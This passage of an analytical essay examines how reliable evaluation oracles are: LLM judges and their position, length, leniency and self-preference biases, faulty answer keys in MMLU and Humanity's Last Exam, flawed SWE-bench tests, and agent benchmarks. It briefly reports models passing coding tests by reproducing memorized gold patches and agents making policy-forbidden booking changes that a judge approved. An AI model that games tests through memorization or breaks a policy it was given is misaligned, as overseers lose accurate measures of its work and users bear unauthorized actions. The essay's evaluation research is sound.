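Human raters have limited time, disagree with one another and often can't check what they read. Many evaluators therefore treat a very capable language model's judgements as correct, as Landesberg and Narayan did with GPT-5. Because the model is then the oracle, its mistakes go uncorrected.

### The case for using a model

The most obvious reason to use a stronger model as the oracle is that human labelling takes a lot of time. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 hours of human work to label the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. At that rate, testing one more model would take another 40 hours.

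Models are also more consistent than human annotators. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether later astronomy papers had answered a research question. When rerun on 90 questions, the judge gave the same label at least 93% of the time, while two human annotators agreed on fewer than half. But its consistency depends on the wording of the prompt. When Mao reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the judge's agreement with its earlier labels fell to a kappa of 0.68.

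A model can also read a long contract or a large codebase in full, and it may know more than any available rater. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank answers to 620 real questions from doctors in 30 specialties. No doctor is an expert in all 30, and the team's own physicians hadn't finished checking the answers when the paper appeared.

### What the first agreement figure compared

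Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice and gave its best-known defence. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better answer in each pair they were shown. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human raters.

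These figures exclude ties, including every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were shown in the opposite order. This removed about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The chatbots also differed widely in quality. Agreement was close to 100% for the most unequal pairs and about 70% for the closest, and an evaluator choosing between two good systems usually has a close pair.

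A judge's lead over people in agreement rates can also be misleading, as it was in He and colleagues' benchmarks. If 80% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

### Position

When a model judges two answers, their order can affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the cause was either the training data or the way these models process text from left to right, but they didn't test either explanation.

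The effect of answer order varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50% for each of 21 judges, and reports gaps from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these the model chose whichever answer came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position.

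A judge with no overall preference for the first or second answer can still be unstable, because it may favour the first in some pairs and the second in others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts how often a judge contradicts itself when the answers swap places. On one set of long outputs, GPT-5.2 did so for 55.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a judge choosing at random.

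The order in which two options are presented can change a judge's choice even when the judge can find the decisive flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other. In 92% of those cases, it identified the flaw when explaining its correct choice.

Evaluators can stop position from favouring either system by showing each one first equally often. Many go further, judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the two verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that recording these ties raised Gemini Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points on ordinary questions. But on adversarial questions with a clear right answer, it lowered every judge's agreement by 3 to 13 points, because many of the verdicts it turned into ties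 had been correct.

### Length and style

A long answer looks thorough, and noticing extra sentences is easier than checking whether they add anything. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

Recent judges still tend to rank longer answers higher. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher out of eight, after they controlled for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can cover more of what a doctor needs. But they also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when paired with unrelated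 questions.

### Leniency towards wrong answers

Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge the feedback on student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Ordinary accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid:

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback rejected | Accuracy | Share of a true gap between systems that remains |
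|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Lenient judge | 96% | 25% | 91% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 37% |

The last column is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A judge multiplies the true difference between two systems by this factor. The judge that accepts everything has the highest accuracy, but it can't tell any two systems apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest accuracy but would show the difference most clearly. Human labelers judged 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. The lenient judge would shrink this 9-point gap to about 2 points.

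One cause is that a judge reads the answer before working out its own. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to maths problems in 14 of 20 cases, including some problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6 of 20, although it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When it first solved the problem in a separate prompt and then received that solution as a reference, it accepted 3 of 20.

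### Preferring its own answers

A model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 placed its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. The other judges also ranked it first overall, so the high figure doesn't by itself show extreme bias.

Ansari and colleagues separated quality from bias by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is 2 places.

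All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers 0.73 places higher than the other models did. This bias doesn't show in its win rate, because it ranked its answers above only 30% of the competing ones. Biases of this size can change the order of closely ranked models, because the average ranks of the five models in the middle spanned only 1.25 places.

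This design can't show that a judge is wrong to favour its own answer. If GPT-5.6 Sol has information about a recent trial that the other models lack, it should rank its own answer higher than they do. Researchers need questions with known answers to distinguish a justified preference from bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used such questions where they could, and the votes of other models as the reference for more subjective tasks. Their test has three steps:

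1. Find a question that the judge itself answered wrongly, and measure how likely it is to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one.
2. Replace its answer with another model's wrong answer and measure again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.

For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers on a general-knowledge test a 65% chance of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, so only 23 points were self-preference. Across the experiments, the same subtraction removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average. Earlier studies had therefore mostly measured the judges' difficulty in recognising wrong answers, whoever wrote them. However, the judges were older models, and the remaining preference tended to be stronger in the larger ones.

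Why any preference remains is unclear. One theory is that judges favour text they find predictable, and their own text usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that the judge found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, self-preference persisted on programming tasks but nearly vanished on medical ones. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the same text received a different score when the stated author changed, which predictability can't explain. Yet when Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

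Even without settling this, an evaluator can hide who wrote each answer and avoid judges from the same family as any system in the comparison. In Ansari and colleagues' data, judges favoured their family's answers by an average of 1.27 places, although this includes the judges' own answers.

### When the reference and the system make the same mistakes

Even an unrelated judge may have learned the same falsehoods as the system it scores. For example, if both learned from an outdated web page that a certain router needs a factory reset, the judge will mark this bad advice as correct.

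As with human labels, a system that shares the reference's mistakes can outscore one that is always right. Suppose the broadband company uses a strong model's answers to yes-or-no questions as its reference.

Let e be the reference's error rate, w the system's error rate, and q the share of questions that both get wrong. The two match when both are right, which happens on 1 − e − w + q of the questions, or when both are wrong, which happens on q. So

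measured score = 1 − e − w + 2q

With a reference that is wrong on 10% of questions, this gives:

| System | Its error rate | Errors it shares with the reference | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Resembles the reference | 12% | 9% | 96% |
| Copies the reference | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The system that resembles the reference makes more than twice as many mistakes as the independent one but scores 10 points higher. If its developer corrects a mistake it shares with the reference, its score falls.

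Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this effect with 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. They first measured how similar two models are, using multiple-choice versions of the questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term depends on the two models' accuracy, since two accurate models often agree because both are right. The measure therefore mainly reflects whether they choose the same wrong answers. The judges then graded free-text answers to the same questions, without an answer key.

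Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing this would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

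### Models that agree with one another but not with people

Agreement between models could be misleading. On Mao's 90 astronomy questions, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different developers, agreed with a kappa of 0.60, but five judge models agreed with a professional annotation team at only 0.17 to 0.26. The team's agreement with Mao, the other human annotator, was also 0.17.

The models may share mistakes, or they may be right more often than the people. The human labels are too unreliable to show which, a problem Mao attributes to categories that left too much room for interpretation. An evaluator who had only compared one model with another would have seen agreement of 0.60 and thought the labels fairly reliable.

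Tang and Qu (2026) had better human data in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Their benchmarks contain pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and a model passes if it assigns the intended sentence a higher probability. Some pairs are faulty because native speakers don't share the intended preference. Tang and Qu asked whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna could find the faulty pairs as well as people could.

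About 20 people judged each of the 348 English pairs. When the models chose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person caught 47%. When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught more faulty pairs but also rejected more good ones. On a measure that counts both kinds of mistake, no model did better than a single human judge in either English or French. The English estimate is imprecise because only 19 of the English pairs were faulty.

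The models' false alarms also tended to fall on harder pairs. In the main test, 10 smaller language models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that Gemini had rejected than on those it had accepted. Removing everything Gemini rejected raised their scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. The ranking of the 10 models hardly changed, so the filter mainly inflated all their scores.

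### Grading questions that the judge can't answer

A judge's mistakes also depend on whether it can answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected expert verdicts on 1,200 answers to questions about finance, maths and reasoning, then divided the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when it was asked to pick the correct answer from two.

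| Reference that the judge received | Questions GPT-4o got right | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference improved its judgements when that answer was right and worsened them when it was wrong. An expert's answer nearly closed the gap between these two cases, so GPT-4o could compare answers but lacked a correct one to compare them with. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one.

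Reference answers written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as experts' answers once people had confirmed that they were correct, so an expert doesn't have to write the reference. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for Zheng and colleagues' benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

These judges are old, and current models can answer many more questions. But evaluators also test current systems on harder questions, so there are still some that a strong judge can't answer.

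### The regress argument

Someone who relies on a stronger model because it is better than people has to explain how she knows that it is. The usual evidence is that the model agrees with people, which leads to a regress:

1. An evaluator trusts the model's verdicts because they match human verdicts.
2. A match shows that the model is right only if the people were right.
3. She wants the model for outputs that people can't judge well.
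4. On those outputs, a match is weak evidence. If the people are wrong, a better model will match them less.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also warns that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth for assessing judges. If we check the model against an even stronger one, we then have to establish whether that one is reliable. There are three common replies to this problem.

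**An evaluator might validate the judge on easier items**, which people can check reliably, and then trust it on the rest. But judges get worse as the items get harder. GPT-4's agreement with people fell from nearly 100% to 70% as the chatbots became more evenly matched, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on questions it couldn't answer. In *JudgeBench* (2024), which uses difficult pairs with an objectively correct choice, one GPT-4o judge was right only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Easy items can therefore rule out a bad judge, but doing well on them doesn't show that a judge is reliable on hard ones. An evaluator who groups the easy items by difficulty can at least see how fast the judge's accuracy is falling.

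The evaluator can **use items whose answers arrive later**, recording the judge's verdicts now and comparing them with what happens. If the judge says a repair will stop a customer's connection from dropping, the next week's line records will show whether it was right, and no rater has to be cleverer than the judge. This is the best of the three replies when the outcome is a plain fact. But it is slow, and many verdicts, such as which of two summaries is clearer, can never be checked this way.

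Events may also need interpreting. Mao compared research questions with papers published after the questions' cutoff date, but two annotators had to decide whether a paper answered a question, and they often disagreed. A model may have been trained on the later papers. To rule this out, Mao has published 200 new questions to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030, when today's judges will probably be out of use.

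**Use judges from independent families.** If models from different developers agree, they may seem unlikely to share a mistake. Different families do help against self-preference, but their errors aren't independent. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. The 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study came from several developers, and their majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four of the judges veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%, but the authors needed human labels to choose the number four. (Combining judges without such labels is a separate problem.)

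An evaluator can also create cases whose answers she already knows. Mao gave GPT-4.1 a question and papers that the search had retrieved for a different one. The model classified the papers as addressing the question it was given in 18 of 90 cases, which revealed a bias without any human labels. The planted flaws in *Tampered ML* work similarly. But such tests catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

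The argument is also weaker when people can check a verdict they couldn't have reached alone. When raters in Zheng and colleagues' study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The raters called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time. This is promising for errors that are easy to confirm once pointed out, such as a wrong date, but when a claim is harder to check, the explanation may only have persuaded the rater.

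### When a model is the better oracle

People and models are both biased, so the better oracle is the one with smaller errors on the task. Suppose a specialist's label costs $20, specialists are right on average, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. With $1,000, the company can buy 50 labels, which give a standard error of 2.8 points. A model can score every reply for very little money, so nearly all its error is bias, and it is the better oracle if that bias is below 2.8 points. With $10,000, the company could buy 500 labels, and the model's bias would have to be below 0.9 points. If the specialists are 5 points too generous on average, a model with a bias of 3 points is better at any budget.

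The company can't measure these biases directly, but the evidence suggests when a strong model is a reasonable oracle: when it has a verified reference answer, or when tests with known answers show that it can do the task and reject wrong outputs. It is also a good choice when the alternative is untrained raters with three minutes per reply. It is a poor choice for judging models from its own family. A model that rarely rejects bad answers is also a poor choice for certifying that a system has reached a given level.

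The hardest case is evaluating a new system that is as capable as the judge. The judge may be unable to answer the questions the new system gets wrong, and the two may make many of the same mistakes. People then have to supply some of the labels, and Dorner and colleagues have proved a limit on how many human labels such a judge can save.

### What happens to old scores when the judge changes

Developers regularly retire models, so a company that uses one as its oracle will eventually have to replace it. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores would probably change more than comparisons between systems, and Mao's results fit this. On the 90 questions, GPT-4.1 used the label "answered" 25 times, while two other judges used it only two and four times. Mao also used all three judges to check four conclusions about which method wrote better questions. None of the 12 results reversed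 a conclusion, though three were ties in which the judge gave both methods zero.

Switching to a better judge can make an improved agent look worse. Suppose 85% of the replies from last year's agent were good, and 90% of this year's are. Both judges accept 96% of good replies, but the old one rejects 25% of bad replies and the new one rejects 60%. If the old judge scored last year's replies and the new judge scores this year's, the acceptance rate falls from about 93% to 90%.

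| | Last year's agent | This year's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| New judge | 87.6% | 90.4% |

If the company compares last year's published score with this year's, it sees a fall from 92.9% to 90.4%. It can avoid this error by keeping the old replies and scoring them again with the new judge, which shows a rise of 2.8 points. That is less than the true improvement of 5 points, but it is in the right direction. The company should also rescore the old replies when it changes the judge's prompt, even if the judge is the same.

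Scoring both sets of replies with both judges also shows whether the judges agree about the improvement. If one judge's scores rise and the other's fall, the company needs trusted labels to tell which is right. Self-preference makes such disagreement more likely when the new judge comes from a different developer. A company that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 as its only judge would remove a bias of nearly 3 places in favour of one contestant and add a bias of about 1 place in favour of another.

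## Do tests, proofs and answer keys provide a true gold standard?

An evaluator who trusts neither raters nor judge models can look for tasks that need neither. For example, a program can check whether a list of names is in alphabetical order, and will give the same verdict every time, however persuasive the system that wrote the list. Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers all seem to remove the need for judgement in this way.

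But someone still has to decide what to check. If a name-sorting program is only checked for whether each name comes after the one before it, returning an empty list will pass. The tester can add a rule that no name may go missing, but she then has to decide whether "de Gaulle" belongs under D or G. Running a mechanical check takes no judgement, but people need judgement to choose the tasks, write the key or the tests, and decide what counts as finished. If they make a mistake, the check repeats it for every system tested.

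### Errors in answer keys

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for years a standard test of what language models know. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of its questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or more than one correct option. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

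Such errors matter most when scores are near the maximum. If a system scores 92%, faulty questions could account for most of the 8 points it lost. If another system scores 94%, the difference between them may come mainly from how they answered those questions.

Harder exams can have worse answer keys because their developers select questions that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 2,500 expert-level questions and included a question only if leading models had failed it. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions the models miss and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question doesn't match the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240). If the models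 had answered 90% of the sound questions correctly, it would have risen to about 34%.

Reviewers might have caught these errors, but they didn't have to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked the chemistry and biology questions with its own agent and human experts. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025). According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the literature supported about half of the answers to the 321 questions audited and left about a fifth open to interpretation.

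Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, the figure would be 25%. So the error rate of an answer key depends on a judgement about how much disagreement counts as an error.

One of FutureHouse's examples shows how an incorrect answer key can reward a wrong answer. The question asks how long a single-dose ampule stays usable once opened in a sterile environment, and the key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded from the official standard that the one-hour limit applies to vials, and that an ampule should be used at once. AI research tools often answer "one hour" too, apparently because of a misleading slide on a government website. Under this key, a tool that repeats the mistake scores higher than one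 that reads the standard correctly.

### What correcting a key does to the scores

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. For the other 689, more than a quarter of the exam, they couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys.

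Zhai and colleagues then retested the models on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only those whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
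| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Every model's score rose, but by different amounts. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. The order on the whole exam stayed the same, so the faulty questions had distorted the models' scores much more than their ranking.

The revised key may have its own bias, because models helped to find the faults and propose repairs. Any model mistakes that convinced the experts are now in the key. Another possible source of bias is that Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. However, Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, slightly less than average.

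Writing out a full solution can prevent some errors in an answer key. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, required this of its contributors, and in several cases it exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Contributors later reviewed one another's questions and rechecked any of their own that every model had failed. Those questions are a sensible place to look for wrong keys, but the recheck would miss a wrong key if some model had made the same mistake as the contributor.

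A correct key may also need a judge to decide whether a written answer matches it, for example whether "about 3.1 kilometres" matches "3,100 m". Phan and colleagues use a language model, o3-mini, for this. Comparing an answer with a key is easier than judging without one, but it isn't purely mechanical.

### Tests that reject correct code

Software tests avoid the matching problem by running the program. *SWE-bench Verified* contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the code from before the repair, then proposes a change to the code, called a *patch*. The patch passes if tests that used to fail now succeed and tests that used to succeed still do. The tests come from the original human repair, known as the *gold patch*.

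OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and discarding the faulty ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, once estimated that only 5–10% of the remaining tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later reported a new audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any faults they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks materially faulty, which amounts to at least about 16% of the whole benchmark.

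In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too *narrow*, requiring details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description given to the model, so a working patch fails if it names the function differently. In another 18.8%, the tests were too *wide*. One gold patch repaired three faults, and its tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

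A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the gold patch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some gold patches or task descriptions. On a faulty task, a pass may be better evidence of memorization than of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

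### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

OpenAI audited tasks that a model had failed, so its audit mainly reveals faults that lower scores. Finding patches that pass undeservedly requires inspecting those that passed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with people who maintain the software. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They decided whether they would *merge* each patch, or accept it into the project. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

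Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR gave them 47 gold patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time therefore scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

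The models, which went up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. Even with these limits, a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of such problems to a maintainer's satisfaction.

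METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often tests reject good code. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but with so few cases, the true rate could be nearly 20%. The samples also differed, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. A patch that fails a faulty test may also be a bad patch, in which case METR's maintainers would agree with the result but OpenAI's engineers would still fault the test.

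### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standard into the benchmark itself. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of well-known open-source projects write the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that misses any blocker scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

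The mergeability judgement is a prediction that a maintainer made in advance and that software applies, since no maintainer reads the model's patch. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The model's own tests must fail on the original, broken code to show that they detect the fault. A language model grades readability and design, and another can adapt the tests when a valid patch uses different names, so that the patch doesn't fail narrow tests like the one for `get_annotation`.

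Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to fail with a good but unusual one. The author also writes four solutions that should earn different scores, and other engineers and a Cognition researcher review the result. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that bad patches seldom pass. But Lu and colleagues report no comparison like METR's, in which maintainers who haven't seen the criteria decide whether to merge the graded patches. Without one, we don't know how often maintainers would merge a patch that clears every blocker, or accept one that scored 0.

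One of their examples shows how much judgement a blocker can involve. The task is to add a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails because it would break if someone later changed where the function sends its text. OpenAI would probably call a test narrow if it rejected working code over such a detail, but it is reasonable for a maintainer to reject the patch. Whether the rejection is a mistake depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure working code or maintainable code.

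Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code that the prompt doesn't mention. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, often because reviewers had found flaws in that patch. In one case, an agent found a security hole. These flaws are further evidence against treating the merged patch as gold, as SWE-bench does.

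| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

The top two models kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth out of eight. Since both the tasks and the criteria changed, we can't tell from these scores which change caused the fall.

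Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, as they did with SWE-bench. But this also makes it hard for outsiders to do the kind of audit that exposed SWE-bench's faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

### One agent, three questions

Agents that act for customers seem easier to check, because their actions leave a record. In *tau2-bench*, an agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can change bookings and orders in a database, subject to a written policy. The benchmark's own score, the *native score*, compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. A deployed service has no such answer key, so companies often ask a model to judge the agent by reading the conversation.

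*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether these methods are interchangeable, using 2,160 conversations. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but it agreed with the native score on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92.3% of the conversations with a failing native score.

To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdict or the benchmark's correct answers. They separately judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The comparison also included a very simple *write check*, based only on whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. The table shows how often each method agreed with the final human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160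 conversations.

| Method | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native score | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Judge that also reads the policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Write check | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The native score is the best of the four automatic methods on the first and third questions, but on policy, none of them beats always answering "yes". A high native score is therefore little evidence that an agent obeys the rules. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8–17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

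The native score isn't a gold standard for the first question either. Im's figures imply that it failed about 20% of the conversations that people considered successful and passed about 16% of those they considered unsuccessful.

The judge's worst failures involved forbidden changes. In one conversation, the agent cancels a booking at the customer's request, although the policy forbids it. The conversation ends politely, so the judge passes it. The judge passed all 11 forbidden changes of this kind in the labelled sample, while the native score and the write check caught every one. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had found correct in every respect.

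But the write check can't show whether a change was the right one. It missed 25 conversations in which the agent was supposed to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Someone must also specify in advance which requests call for a change, so the check still depends on human judgement.

The human labels are least reliable on policy. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, reached a kappa of only 0.31 on that question, even after meeting to agree on the criterion and labelling it again. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but the main results also held on the labels they had agreed on from the start.

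By these labels, the agents handled 57% of requests correctly, followed the policy in 69% of conversations and made the right decision about changing data in 56%. A single success rate can't measure all three, and different failures need different fixes. For example, an agent that makes forbidden changes may need a lock on the database, while one that cancels the wrong booking may need better instructions.

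Checks of the final state can also reward doing nothing. When the correct response is to refuse a request, an agent that never replies passes, because the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), quoted in the comments on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, found that the original tau-bench counted empty responses as successes, and estimated that such trivial successes inflated performance by 38%. Checks can also become inaccurate when the websites they rely on change. This broke some of the checks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, so agents' performance on tasks in the Chrome browser appeared 28% lower than it was.

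### What a proof checker verifies

Formal proof comes closest to a true gold standard. In a system such as Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A confident style doesn't affect the result, and the checker finds a gap on page 200 as reliably as one on page 1. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement unless the checker has a bug or someone has slipped in an extra assumption, which the software can list.

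Whether that statement says what its author meant is a separate question. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalise it like this:

For every number N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, with q − p ≤ 2.

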